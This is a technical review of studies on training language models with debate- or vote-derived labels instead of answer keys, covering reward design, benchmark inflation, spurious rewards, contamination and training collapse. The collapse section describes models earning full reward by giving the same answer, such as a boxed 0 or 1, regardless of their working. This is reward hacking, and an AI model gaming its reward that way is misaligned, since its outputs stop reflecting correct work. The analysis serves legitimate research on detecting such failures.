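Srivastava and colleagues get their labels by having three agents debate each problem under the Reflect-Critique-Refine prompt. They then use GRPO to train a single model to reach the debate's answer on its own. The trained model replaces its earlier version in the next round of debates, so the labels change only between rounds.

The program also summarizes the reasoning in each debate, keeping steps that more than one agent used or that introduced new algebra. But the training step in the published algorithm never uses this summary. The model writes eight new traces from the problem alone, and the debate affects their scores only through its final answer.

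The reward for a trace of n tokens is

2 × (1 if the answer matches the vote, otherwise 0) + 0.5 × (format score) + 0.5 × e^(−n/120).

The format score checks whether the trace puts its reasoning and answer inside the required tags, and the last term favours shorter traces. A correctly formatted 120-token trace scores 2.68 if it matches the vote and 0.68 if it does not. A matching trace always scores at least 2 and any other trace at most 1, so in a group whose answers differ, matching the vote outweighs format and length combined.

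In a unanimous group, the traces' rewards differ only through format and length, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies those small differences. Suppose all eight traces match the vote and have the right format, but four are 100 tokens long and four are 200. The shorter traces get a brevity score of 0.22 and an advantage of +1, while the longer ones get 0.09 and −1. These advantages are as large as if the group had split evenly over the answer.

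The table gives the accuracy of a single answer before and after one round.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM-Plus | MATH | ARC-Challenge | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 62.8 → 73.1 | 42.0 → 55.9 | 45.1 → 52.2 | 69.2 → 68.4 | 19.4 → 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.1 → 86.1 | 61.8 → 69.5 | 61.4 → 67.1 | 83.5 → 84.0 | 28.1 → 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.7 → 88.3 | 68.6 → 74.7 | 73.1 → 77.2 | 87.2 → 90.9 | 32.8 → 35.2 |
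| Qwen2.5-14B | 92.8 → 93.7 | 71.8 → 78.9 | 76.2 → 80.1 | 90.3 → 93.1 | 41.3 → 43.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 72.6 → 75.1 | 45.7 → 53.8 | 39.8 → 43.8 | 73.1 → 77.2 | 26.1 → 30.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.7 → 86.8 | 55.6 → 66.2 | 46.7 → 49.4 | 77.7 → 86.5 | 27.5 → 34.1 |

On GSM-Plus, the models gained 8.92 points on average. After training, each model alone did slightly better than three untrained copies of it had done in a debate. On ARC-Challenge, Llama-3.1-8B gained 8.9 points, Qwen2.5-3B barely changed and Qwen2.5-1.5B did slightly worse.

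These figures somewhat overstate the gains. For GSM8K, GSM-Plus and ARC-Challenge, Srivastava and colleagues list test scores for six combinations of training length and temperature, and most of the scores above are the best of the six. The GSM-Plus gain averages about 4.9 points across all six. For the 14B model on GSM-Plus, the highest score listed is 75.9%, three points below the score in the main results. The abstract reports an average gain of 5.8% on benchmarks outside the training data, but the individual changes in the paper average about 2.5 points.

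Qwen2.5-7B got worse on GSM8K under all six combinations. Srivastava and colleagues read its traces and concluded that relying too much on shortcuts hurt it on easier questions. The brevity term may be responsible, because the model already solved 94% of the GSM8K training problems, so most of its groups were probably unanimous and the reward favored little except shortness. When it trained on the harder GSM-Plus problems instead, its GSM8K score rose to 91.8%.

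### Whether the reward uses only the voted answer

The main text describes the two-point term as "answer correctness", which could mean a match with either the answer key or the vote. The formula compares each trace with the consensus answer from the debate, so in the main text the term means a match with the vote. An earlier version of the paper labels the weight "vote".

The appendix lists an answer correctness reward with the same weight but does not specify where the correct answer comes from. It also leaves out brevity and adds rewards for numeric answers and for counting tags. The code's documentation describes the method as "ground-truth-free" and mentions five reward functions, one more than the appendix, worth up to 4 points.

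The voted answer is the most likely reading, since it fits both the formula and the method's stated purpose. Anyone reusing the code can confirm this by deleting the answer key from the training data and checking that training still runs.

### The second round and the effect of temperature

A second round of debate and training brought no further improvement. The table shows the reported first-round score and the best of four second-round settings.

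| Model | GSM8K: start, round 1, round 2 | GSM-Plus: start, round 1, round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 62.8, 73.1, 72.2 | 42.0, 55.9, 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.1, 86.1, 86.1 | 61.8, 69.5, 68.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.7, 88.3, 88.2 | 68.6, 74.7, 73.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 72.6, 75.1, 73.6 | 45.7, 53.8, 52.4 |

The comparison slightly favours the first round, which had six settings to choose from, while the second had four. Still, none of the eight scores rose in the second round. By these figures, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 5.8 points on GSM-Plus, although the paper's text gives the loss as 2.8.

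A lower temperature often made training more stable. In the first round, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 55.9% on GSM-Plus after 10,000 steps at temperature 0.2 and 19.0% at 0.8. In the second round, Llama-3.2-3B scored 64.3% on GSM8K after 5,000 steps at 0.2 and 35.6% at 0.8. But in its first round on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.15% after 10,000 steps at 0.2 and 85.2% at 0.8, so a low temperature does not always prevent a failed run.

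Srivastava and colleagues attribute the losses to drift. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the divergence between one round's model and the next was 0.37 at temperature 1, 0.19 at 0.4 and 0.11 at 0. The last figure is puzzling if the temperature applied to the training samples, because at temperature 0 all eight traces would be identical and the reward could not change the model. The temperature may instead have applied to the debates. For models of up to 3 billion parameters, Srivastava and colleagues lower the temperature from 0.7 in the first round to 0.3 in later ones.

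*TTRL* recommends the opposite for difficult problems, a temperature of 1 rather than 0.6, because more varied traces let the model explore more. A higher temperature may work better while the model still has much to learn, and a lower one once further training mainly adds drift.

### Why two studies rank the objectives differently

Srivastava and colleagues compared SFT, DPO and GRPO on labels from their debates. The first four columns of figures are from that comparison, and the last column gives their GRPO scores at two temperatures after only 2,000 steps.

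| Model, GSM-Plus | Before | SFT | DPO | GRPO | GRPO, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42.0% | 47.3% | 51.3% | 55.9% | 47.5% and 52.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.8% | 58.3% | 64.3% | 69.5% | 66.2% and 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.6% | 67.9% | 69.9% | 74.7% | 64.7% and 67.8% |

GRPO beat DPO by about five points for each model. Samanta and colleagues instead found that DPO beat GRPO for every model except Phi-4B. Average single-answer accuracy in their study was 46.6% after DPO and 38.6% after GRPO.

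Training length is the most plausible explanation. After 2,000 steps, GRPO had no consistent advantage over the DPO scores in the table, and it pulled ahead only in longer runs. One round for a 7B model took Srivastava and colleagues about 68 hours on one A100 GPU, while the GRPO runs that Samanta and colleagues timed took 2.2 to 7.7 GPU-hours. The hardware and response lengths differed, but the gap is large enough that GRPO may not have had time to catch up in the shorter runs.

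The supply of rejected traces could matter too. The fairly weak models in Samanta and colleagues' debates often still disagreed when the debate ended, so DPO had plenty of pairs. Srivastava and colleagues stop a debate once the agents agree, and they do not explain where DPO's rejected traces came from. If those traces came only from debates that never reached agreement, DPO had few pairs, all from the problems with the least reliable labels.

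Their version of GRPO also rewarded format and brevity, which Samanta and colleagues did not. DPO had no such terms, so part of GRPO's lead may come from more readable answers. GRPO may also have benefited from more tuning. The methods were compared after 10,000 steps, when Qwen2.5-1.5B trained with GRPO scored 55.9% at one temperature and 19.0% at the other. The lower score would have put GRPO last. The paper does not report a similar search for SFT or DPO.

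Memory-saving techniques are unlikely to explain the five-point gap, because both studies trained small sets of added weights on top of a compressed model. With 2,400 questions, the gap is also unlikely to be due to which test problems happened to be chosen, but it might be due to variation between training runs. Across Samanta and colleagues' three runs with Llama-8B on GSM8K, GRPO's single-answer scores had a standard deviation of 6.0 points, compared with 0.3 for DPO.

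In both studies, SFT generally did worst, and GRPO sometimes failed badly with Llama models on GSM8K. In Samanta and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3B dropped 22 points when trained with GRPO on first-round votes. In the other study, a slightly different Llama-3B fell from 72.6% to 2.7% after 10,000 steps at the higher temperature.

### Choosing between SFT, DPO and GRPO

DPO is the better starting point for a small model with about a thousand problems and a limited budget, especially if the debates often end in disagreement. It takes little compute, and its results vary less between runs. If most debates are unanimous, KTO can use the traces that DPO would leave out. SFT is useful mainly as a baseline, or to teach a model the answer format before other training.

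GRPO makes more sense with thousands of problems and enough computation for a long run. It also needs a few hundred held-out problems with known answers to choose the temperature and the stopping point. A developer should save the model every thousand steps or so, because the final model may be far worse than an earlier one. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, fell from 84.9% to 0.15% on GSM8K between steps 5,000 and 10,000. If the reward includes a brevity term, skipping unanimous groups or not dividing that term by the standard deviation is safer.

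To compare the methods fairly, a developer can train each one on the same labels with the same number of GPU-hours, try the same number of settings for each, and repeat each method's best setting at least three times. The final scores should come from problems that were not used to choose the settings.

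## How much of the gain depends on correct labels

In several experiments, ground-truth labels train a model that is barely better than one trained on labels from a vote, even though the vote is often wrong. Wrong labels may do little harm to training, or much of the measured gain may have little to do with the labels, and there is evidence for both explanations.

### Voted labels against ground-truth labels

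Samanta and colleagues repeated their training on MATH and GSM8K with ground-truth labels in place of the debates' answers. The table shows accuracy averaged over four models and both datasets.

| Method | One answer, ground truth | One answer, debate labels | Final vote, ground truth | Final vote, debate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 35.7% | 36.2% | 51.6% | 51.6% |
| KTO | 40.2% | 48.9% | 52.3% | 62.1% |
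| KTO, leaving out Llama-3B | 47.0% | 47.6% | 62.2% | 61.8% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 51.5% | 62.0% | 62.5% |
| GRPO | 44.5% | 42.8% | 60.3% | 59.5% |

Debate labels did better than ground-truth labels in 17 of the 32 single-answer comparisons, and by an average of 2.4 points across all 32. Most of that lead comes from two runs. Llama-3B trained by KTO on ground-truth labels scored 12.5% on MATH and 27.3% on GSM8K, less than half its accuracy before training. With debate labels it scored 39.2% and 66.3%. Without those two runs, the average lead is 0.4 points.

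Samanta and colleagues take the failed ground-truth runs as a sign that debate labels give a more stable signal. A bad run seems a more likely explanation, because when they trained the same model with KTO on three datasets together, it scored 47.8% on MATH with ground-truth labels and 48.0% with debate labels. The comparison also appears to use one run per setting, which is too few to detect a difference of a few points. The two sources of labels look roughly equal here partly because some ground-truth runs went wrong. With GRPO, ground-truth labels gave better results in six of the eight single-answer comparisons.

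### What a wrong vote rewards

A wrong label can still give many traces the correct reward. Suppose a model writes eight traces for the cyclist problem, whose answer is 27. One trace answers 27, two answer 0, and the other five give five different wrong answers, so the vote picks 0 as the label. The table shows each trace's advantage in GRPO, without dividing by the standard deviation.

| Answer | Traces | Advantage with the ground-truth label | Advantage with the vote |
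|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 1 | +0.875 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 2 | −0.125 | +0.75 |
| Five other wrong answers | 5 | −0.125 | −0.25 |

Five of the seven wrong traces correctly get a score of 0. This works only when the wrong answers are spread over different values. If five traces had answered 0 and three had answered 27, the vote would have reversed every score.

Counting correct scores makes the vote look better than it is, though. The cosine between two sets of advantages is 1 if they push in the same direction and −1 if they push in opposite directions. It is −0.22 for the scattered traces and −1 for the concentrated ones. In general, multiplying each trace's two advantages and adding the results gives

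−(number of right traces × number of traces with the winning wrong answer) / group size,

which is never positive. Judged by its scores alone, then, a wrong vote does not help on its own problem, and at best it does little harm. If training on wrong votes improves a model anyway, the improvement probably comes from the other problems.

### Why errors can cancel across problems

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) make that argument in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. A gradient is the direction in which training on a problem would move the model's weights. GRPO adds up the gradients from a batch of problems and makes one change to the weights, which all the problems share, so a problem's own label has little influence on how the model's output on that problem changes. With 64 to 128 problems in a batch, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of that change.

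On this account, the effect of the errors depends on whether those from different problems point in the same direction. A hundred errors of equal size add up to about ten times one error if their directions are unrelated, and to a hundred times one if they share a direction. Careful algebra and finishing the calculation help on many problems, so the gradients from correct labels have a shared component, and their total grows faster than the total of unrelated errors.

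Wilson and colleagues split the update from voted labels into a part along the ground-truth update and a part at right angles to it. The size of the second part relative to the ground-truth update, M, measures how far the vote misdirects training:

M² = ε × (s / g)² × (1 + (εB − 1)c) / (1 + (B − 1)d).

Here B is the number of problems in the batch, and ε is the share with wrong labels. An error has typical size s, and a ground-truth gradient has typical size g. The average alignment between different problems is c for their errors and d for their ground-truth gradients.

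Suppose 30% of labels are wrong, s equals g, and d is 0.02. If the errors are unrelated (c = 0), M is 0.22 with 256 problems and 0.12 with 1,024, and it keeps falling as the batch grows. If c is 0.02 instead, M is 0.35 with 256 problems and 0.32 with 1,024, and it never falls below 0.30, because more data can't average out a mistake that recurs in the same form.

### Measuring the two updates

To test this, they recorded a compressed gradient for every trace and then calculated what the update would have been under different rewards. Even with ground-truth rewards, different problems produce different updates, so they compared updates from separate halves of the data.

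| Model | Cosine, ground truth with ground truth | Cosine, vote with ground truth | Vote with ground truth, corrected for sampling noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

The last column estimates how closely the updates would agree if the number of problems were unlimited. Values above 1 are due to sampling error. The margins of error for the Llama models are about 7 points either way, so a modest difference could go undetected.

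The result is striking because the labels were so poor. By the paper's figures, the majority answer was right on about 88 of the 256 problems in Qwen3-4B's first batch. On another 76, that answer was wrong but at least one trace was right. The update from voted labels still raised the expected ground-truth reward on 82% of those 76 problems, almost entirely because of the other problems in the batch.

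On the remaining 92 problems, no trace was right. Ground-truth labels give no signal on these problems, so the main comparison excludes them, but a vote can still reward a wrong answer. When Wilson and colleagues included them, the corrected cosine stayed close to 1, at 0.985, while the misdirection in the actual batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75. On hard problem sets, where such problems are common, a developer would need larger batches to average out the errors.

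They also corrupted ground-truth rewards on Qwen3-1.7B. In one version, they flipped rewards at random. In the other, they flipped the same share by a rule, marking the longest correct traces wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right.

| Share flipped | Corrected cosine, random flips | Corrected cosine, flips by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

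Systematic labeling errors destroyed the direction, while random errors at the same rate left it intact. An audit should therefore record what the wrong labels have in common as well as what share of labels are wrong.

Wilson and colleagues tested plain voting, not debate, and debate could make errors more systematic. Srivastava and colleagues saw agents prefer the longer of two conflicting solutions. If length settled many debates, the labels would contain shared errors that do not cancel out. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens.

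### Where ground-truth labels still win

Even when voted and ground-truth labels produce similar single updates, the results can differ after many updates. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B twice on the same problems, once with each type of label. After 20 steps, single-answer accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 points with voted labels and 26.2 points with ground-truth labels. The accuracy of a vote over 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with voted labels and to 84.5% with ground-truth labels.

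Training on the voted labels improved answers to problems outside the training set. Of 66 hard problems where the original model's majority answer was wrong, 13 had a correct majority answer after training, about three times the number expected from resampling. Three of 68 correct majority answers became wrong.

Doubling the batch did not close the gap with training on ground-truth labels, so misdirection within a batch probably isn't the cause. The errors in successive steps pointed slightly in the same direction, so they may have accumulated. At step 10, training on ground-truth labels scored 4.9 points higher on a 64-way vote over the hard problems, while two runs with the same reward differed by a point or less. Yet the paper describes the lead as smaller than the variation between runs.

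The age of the labels mattered too. At step 20, a vote by the original model was almost as accurate as a vote by the current one (correct on 33% of problems, against 35%), but labels from the original model delivered only 63% of the ground-truth part of the update, compared with 98% for labels from the current model. Methods that run all their debates before training may have the same problem.

Wilson and colleagues also used earlier results to calculate how much of the gain from ground-truth labels each label-free method recovered. GRPO on votes recovered 98% for Qwen2.5-3B and 69% for Llama-3.2-3B. A similar method recovered 55% for Qwen3-14B. *TTRL* recovered about 110%, but it trained on the test questions, while the ground-truth run it was compared with did not.

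### Models that memorise wrong labels

Some models tolerate far more wrong labels than others. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) replaced some ground-truth labels with the model's own most common wrong answer, much as a mistaken majority vote would. In most settings, corrupting 30% of labels made little difference. Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science with up to 70% of labels corrupted. Llama models got worse at 50%, as did a Qwen model on graph puzzles, which its pretraining probably covered little.

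When a majority vote replaced ground truth entirely, only the mathematics-specialised Qwen model improved. This is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect cosines for Llama, which Wilson and colleagues measured only at the start of training, unless the problem arises later. Rahman and colleagues reused up to 2,048 problems for hundreds of steps, so they repeatedly trained the model on the same wrong labels. Llama's training reward rose almost as fast with badly corrupted labels as with clean ones, which suggests that it was memorising the wrong labels.

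They trace the difference to whether a model's reasoning supports its answers before reinforcement learning begins. Llama often reached right answers through reasoning that did not justify them. A 3-billion-parameter Llama was able to learn from votes after additional pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematics, followed by SFT on verified reasoning traces, so it still relied on correct labels earlier in training. SFT on final solutions alone did not enable it to learn from votes.

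### Gains from finishing and formatting

Samanta and colleagues also estimated how much of their gain came from finishing answers and formatting them correctly. The largest gain outside mathematics was on CommonsenseQA, where Qwen-2B's accuracy rose 59.6 points, from 3.8% to 63.4%. Before training, another 38.8% of its responses contained the right answer in the wrong format, such as "The answer is A" without the required box. After training, 0.6% did. Better formatting therefore accounts for 38.2 points of the gain, leaving 21.4 points from other sources.

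In a separate calculation, they attribute 18.6 of the 59.6 points to finishing within the 256-token limit and the remaining 41 points (69%) to better reasoning. But those 41 points include the gain from formatting. If no response had both problems, formatting and finishing would together explain 56.8 points, leaving about three for reasoning. Some responses probably had both, so the gain from reasoning is somewhere between 3 and 21 points.

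The paper's estimates of how much of the gain comes from finishing answers also look too low on mathematics. Before training, Qwen-2B ran out of tokens on 82.8% of MATH problems, yet the paper attributes none of its 12.2-point gain on MATH to finishing more answers. Doubling the token limit raised the untrained model's score from 10.4% to 32.8%. The next table compares the two limits, using models trained on three mathematics datasets together.

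| Model and problems | Untrained, 256 tokens | Gain from training | Untrained, 512 tokens | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2B, MATH | 10.4% | +12.2 | 32.8% | +15.6 |
| Qwen-2B, GSM8K | 27.0% | +27.8 | 47.4% | +24.6 |
| Qwen-2B, MathQA | 7.4% | +21.4 | 18.8% | +22.2 |
| Llama-3B, MATH | 32.0% | +21.2 | 60.8% | +6.4 |
| Llama-3B, GSM8K | 69.6% | +10.8 | 76.8% | −0.2 |
| Llama-3B, MathQA | 24.6% | +21.6 | 43.0% | +11.2 |

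With a higher token limit, Llama-3B's gain disappears on GSM8K and falls by two-thirds on MATH. Qwen-2B's gains persist at 512 tokens, though many of its answers may still have been unfinished. In a test with 2,048 tokens, where no response was cut off, training raised Qwen-2B's accuracy from 48.2% to 54.4% on MATH and from 50.8% to 75.5% on GSM8K. The GSM8K gain is the best evidence in the paper that training on debates did more than shorten answers. Some of that gain might still come from better formatting, an effect the paper separates out only for multiple-choice tests.

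### A science score below guessing

A large gain can be misleading when the final score is still below chance. On GPQA, Qwen-2B went from 0.4% to 16.7% and Llama-3B from 0.7% to 11.4%. The prompt asks for a single letter, so guessing among the four options would score 25%. The paper's abstract reports Qwen-2B's 16.3-point rise as strong generalisation.

Qwen-2B's starting score of 0.4% is two questions out of 448. The program must have found hardly any answers it could accept, because a model that knew nothing but always named a letter would get about 112 right. Qwen-2B's final score of 16.7% is what a model would get by guessing if it gave a readable answer two-thirds of the time.

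With 512 tokens, both trained models scored 23.7%. The standard error on 448 questions is about two points, so this score is indistinguishable from guessing. The models may have learned something about science, but these scores are not evidence that they did.

### Gains from random rewards

If form explains part of the gain, a reward unrelated to correctness might work too. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five rewards and measured its MATH-500 accuracy, which was 49.4% before training.

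| Reward | Gain |
|---|---|
| Ground-truth label | +29.1 |
| Majority answer from 64 samples of the original model | +27.1 |
| Majority answer, using only problems where it was wrong | +24.1 |
| Random, 1 or 0 with equal chance | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | +13.8 |

Training only on wrong votes produced more than four-fifths of the gain from correct labels, and random rewards produced almost three-quarters. Voting's success on this model is therefore very weak evidence that the votes supplied knowledge. On Llama and OLMo models, rewards unrelated to correctness mostly failed to help or did harm. Shao and colleagues found that *TTRL*'s method often failed on these models too.

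They suggest that the rewards strengthened the Qwen model's existing habit of writing Python code in its reasoning without running it. It did so in 65% of answers before training and over 90% after. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. But if these accuracies had stayed fixed, using code in every answer would have raised the score only to 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points. The switch to code can explain about half of the gain from random rewards, so something else must also have improved.

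GRPO's clipping can give a random reward a consistent effect. A token with a probability of 0.1 stops gaining from an update at 0.12, but the limit for a token at 0.9 is 1.08, which a probability can never reach. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues argue that this asymmetry strengthens behaviour that was already likely. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly concludes that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the variety of the model's output, without using any information in the reward.

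### Test problems the model has already seen

The Qwen model might instead have been recalling answers. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each test problem and checked whether they could write the rest word for word.

| Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
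| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, often without seeing what the problem asked. It almost never managed this on tests published after its training. *TTRL* reports its largest gains on the three tests that Qwen had evidently seen.

Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On these problems, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen. Random rewards made training unstable without a reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. Shao and colleagues similarly found that on AIME 2025, ground-truth labels clearly outperformed the other rewards, which changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

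They conclude that contamination, not Qwen's strength in mathematics, explains the gains from bad rewards. The memorisation is hard to dispute, but the experiment does not fully support the conclusion, because a habit that helps with competition problems might not help with the narrow skill of evaluating long expressions. *Exploration vs Exploitation* replies that its training data does not overlap with Qwen's. However, this relies on the sources Qwen's developers listed, and even if the training problems were new to Qwen, the test problems might not have been. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers in the model that seem to switch it from reasoning to recall. But it treats every question the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which assumes much of what it needs to prove.

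The prompt also affects how large the gain appears. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat format considerably lowered the untrained model's accuracy, and that much of the apparent gain from training only restored the accuracy it had without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least raise accuracy more than a better prompt does.

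### Reliability or new ability

Suppose a model finds the right answer in 20 of 64 samples before training and in 50 afterwards. It has become more reliable, a change researchers call sharpening, but it could already solve the problem. To show a new ability, a study would need to find problems that the trained model solves and the original model could not solve in many attempts.

Most of the evidence suggests that training sharpens abilities the model already has. In Wilson and colleagues' run with voted labels, single-answer accuracy on the hardest MATH-500 problems rose from 18.5% to 37.4%, while the accuracy of a 64-way vote rose only from 50.3% to 58.5%. Samanta and colleagues report that the share of MATH problems solved at least once in 20 attempts rose by 22.4 points, which may reflect either new ability or more answers being finished within 256 tokens. Wu and colleagues found that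 accuracy on clean arithmetic exceeded their estimate of the original model's ceiling, but only with correct rewards.

Sharpening is still useful because most users ask a question only once. But training on votes may stop improving the model once it reliably gives the answers it already favours.

### Controls for a training study

A convincing experiment on voted labels would include most of these checks:

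- Train on ground-truth labels under the same conditions, with several runs of each version. A ground-truth run that ends below its starting point calls for another run.
- Train with random rewards and with rewards for format alone. Only the gain beyond these can be credited to the votes.
- Corrupt ground-truth labels at random until they are as inaccurate as the votes. If the votes do worse, their errors are probably systematic.
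- Give the untrained model its best prompt and enough tokens to finish, and report how many answers were cut off or unreadable before and after training.
- Test on problems written after the model's training data was collected, or on freshly generated ones.
- Include at least one model from outside the Qwen family.
- Report the score that guessing would achieve, and the accuracy of a vote over many samples from the original model.

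For debate, the study also needs a model trained on plain votes over the same number of traces.

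## Collapse during repeated training, and the safeguards against it

A model trained on labels chosen by vote can gain accuracy over the first few hundred steps and then lose all of that gain later in the same run. When the votes come from the model being trained, it can earn more reward by solving more problems or by giving the same answer to a problem more often, and the second is usually easier. This can lead to collapse, in which the model's outputs converge on the same answers and accuracy falls while agreement among the outputs stays high.

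### From 55% wrong to 100% wrong

Suppose a problem has two possible answers and the model gives the wrong one 55% of the time. A trace earns a reward when its answer matches the majority vote, so the model would earn the maximum reward by always giving the same answer, right or wrong. Because the wrong answer is more common at the start, it usually wins the vote, and training then makes the model give it more often.

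He and colleagues derive the size of that push. If the label stayed the same and training ran until nothing more changed, the share p of traces that give the labelled answer would become

p* = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

where β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the model that cast the vote. In other words, training multiplies the odds, p / (1 − p), by e^(1/β). A single update goes only part of the way. The table supposes that each one multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 1.5, from a starting point of 0.55 / 0.45 = 1.22.

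| Updates | Traces with the wrong answer | Chance that a vote over 33 traces picks it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0% | 72% |
| 1 | 64.7% | 96% |
| 2 | 73.3% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 80.5% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 90.3% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 98.6% | over 99.9% |

The middle column assumes that every vote picks the wrong answer, but the first vote would pick the right one 28% of the time. One such vote would be enough to put the right answer ahead, at 55%. If we allow for these correct votes, the model still settles permanently on the wrong answer about 78% of the time. A larger vote would raise that percentage.

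He et al. prove that the majority answer's share converges to 100% as long as the first majority never changes and every update strengthens it. They also trained Qwen3-1.7B on 25 MATH-500 problems one at a time, using a reward for confident text instead of a vote. The model's greedy answer changed between right and wrong on only three of the problems, and on the other 22 the model only became more confident.

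A model trained on a single problem gets no further training signal once all its traces agree, which limits the damage. A model trained on thousands of problems can earn the full reward, even on problems it has never seen, by giving the same answer to all of them. It may drift towards this through hard problems, where its traces give so many different answers that a default guess such as 0 or 1 can win with a few votes. Each win reinforces guessing that default, which the model can do on any problem, whereas learning a correct solution may not help it with other problems at all.

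### Self-Rewarded Training

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) observed this outcome in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, using a method they call Self-Rewarded Training. At each step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generated 32 traces for each of 16 problems, and the method rewarded the traces whose answers matched the majority answer for that problem. The training algorithm, a relative of GRPO, compared each trace's reward with the average of the others. They trained on three sets of problems and tested on recent AIME and AMC problems.

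| Training set | Problems | Steps per pass | Result compared with ground-truth labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, 1983–2023 | 919 | 57 | Similar or better over ten passes |
| MATH | 12,000 | 750 | Similar at first, then collapse after more than two passes |
| DAPO, a harder competition set | 17,398 | 1,087 | Similar until step 400 to 600, then collapse |

At its peak, the model had roughly doubled its original accuracy on all three sets. On DAPO, its peak accuracy was about 75% of what training on ground-truth labels eventually reached, and it peaked before finishing its first pass through the set. The AIME run didn't collapse, but its ten passes came to only about 570 steps, around the point where the DAPO run was peaking, so a longer run might have collapsed too.

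After 1,200 steps on DAPO, the model ended its responses with a boxed 1 regardless of the problem, usually after a few meaningless fragments of text. The reward and the divergence from the original model had both jumped just as test accuracy fell. Qwen3-14B, a larger model from a later generation, also collapsed on DAPO.

### Right working, then zero

Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 1,024 science problems, using labels from a vote over 16 traces. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps as the model converged on a single answer.

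In two printed responses from step 846, the model solved the problem correctly but then gave 0 as its final answer. One problem asked for a sucrose solution of a given concentration, and the model worked out that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose. The other asked for the top speed of a wheel driven by a constant torque τ₀ against a resistance of k times its speed, and the model derived τ₀/k. Both responses earned the full reward because all the traces agreed on 0.

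The model could evidently still do some of the scientific reasoning, but because the reward depended only on the final answer, training had led it to give answers that no longer followed from its working. A person can easily spot this kind of collapse by reading a few traces, but a program that checks only the boxed answers would record perfect agreement.

### Agreement without accuracy

Agreement can also rise faster than accuracy without a sharp collapse. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 30 AIME problems from 2024, once with voted labels and once with ground-truth labels. Agreement rose much faster with voted labels. Accuracy stopped improving around step 125, after agreement reached its upper limit.

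The final scores were 22.1% with voted labels and 62.7% with ground truth. That gap overstates the harm from voting, because the test used the training problems and the model trained on ground truth could have memorised their answers. The agreement curves are more informative. A model trained on true labels also becomes more consistent, but its consistency rises only as fast as its accuracy.

### How far the training scales

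He and colleagues looked for settings that would avoid collapse altogether. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on DAPO while varying the temperature, the batch size, the penalty for divergence and the number of traces. Voted labels matched or beat ground-truth labels early on, but nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

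Four passes in 1,000 steps implies about 70 problems per step, so that model had worked through roughly 70,000 problems before it collapsed. The model in Self-Rewarded Training peaked after 6,400 to 9,600 problems. The models also differ, so a step count from one study is a poor guide to when another run will fail.

Voting and one other confidence measure declined more gradually than most of the alternatives. Rewarding the total probability of a trace led to very short answers, because each extra token lowers the total, and rewarding low uncertainty per token led to repetition. He et al. suggest using the step at which a model collapses as a quick test of how much it would gain from reinforcement learning with true labels. For longer training, they favour rewards based on checks outside the model, such as running a program or verifying a proof.

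### What to monitor

Rising agreement is ambiguous, because it accompanies both learning and collapse. It helps to compare the answers within each problem with the answers pooled over many problems. The usual measure of spread is entropy,

H = −Σ qᵢ × log₂ qᵢ,

where qᵢ is the share of traces that give answer i. If a model gives a different unanimous answer to each of 100 problems, the entropy within every problem is 0 but the pooled entropy is log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. If 90 of the problems now get the answer 1 and the other ten keep their own answers, the pooled entropy falls to 0.8 bits.

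| Measure | Each problem settles on its own answer | One answer spreads to every problem |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Rises | Rises, often suddenly |
| Entropy within a problem | Falls | Falls |
| Entropy pooled over problems | Stays high | Falls |
| Share of the commonest final answer | Stays low | Rises |
| Accuracy on a labelled set | Rises, levels off or falls | Falls |

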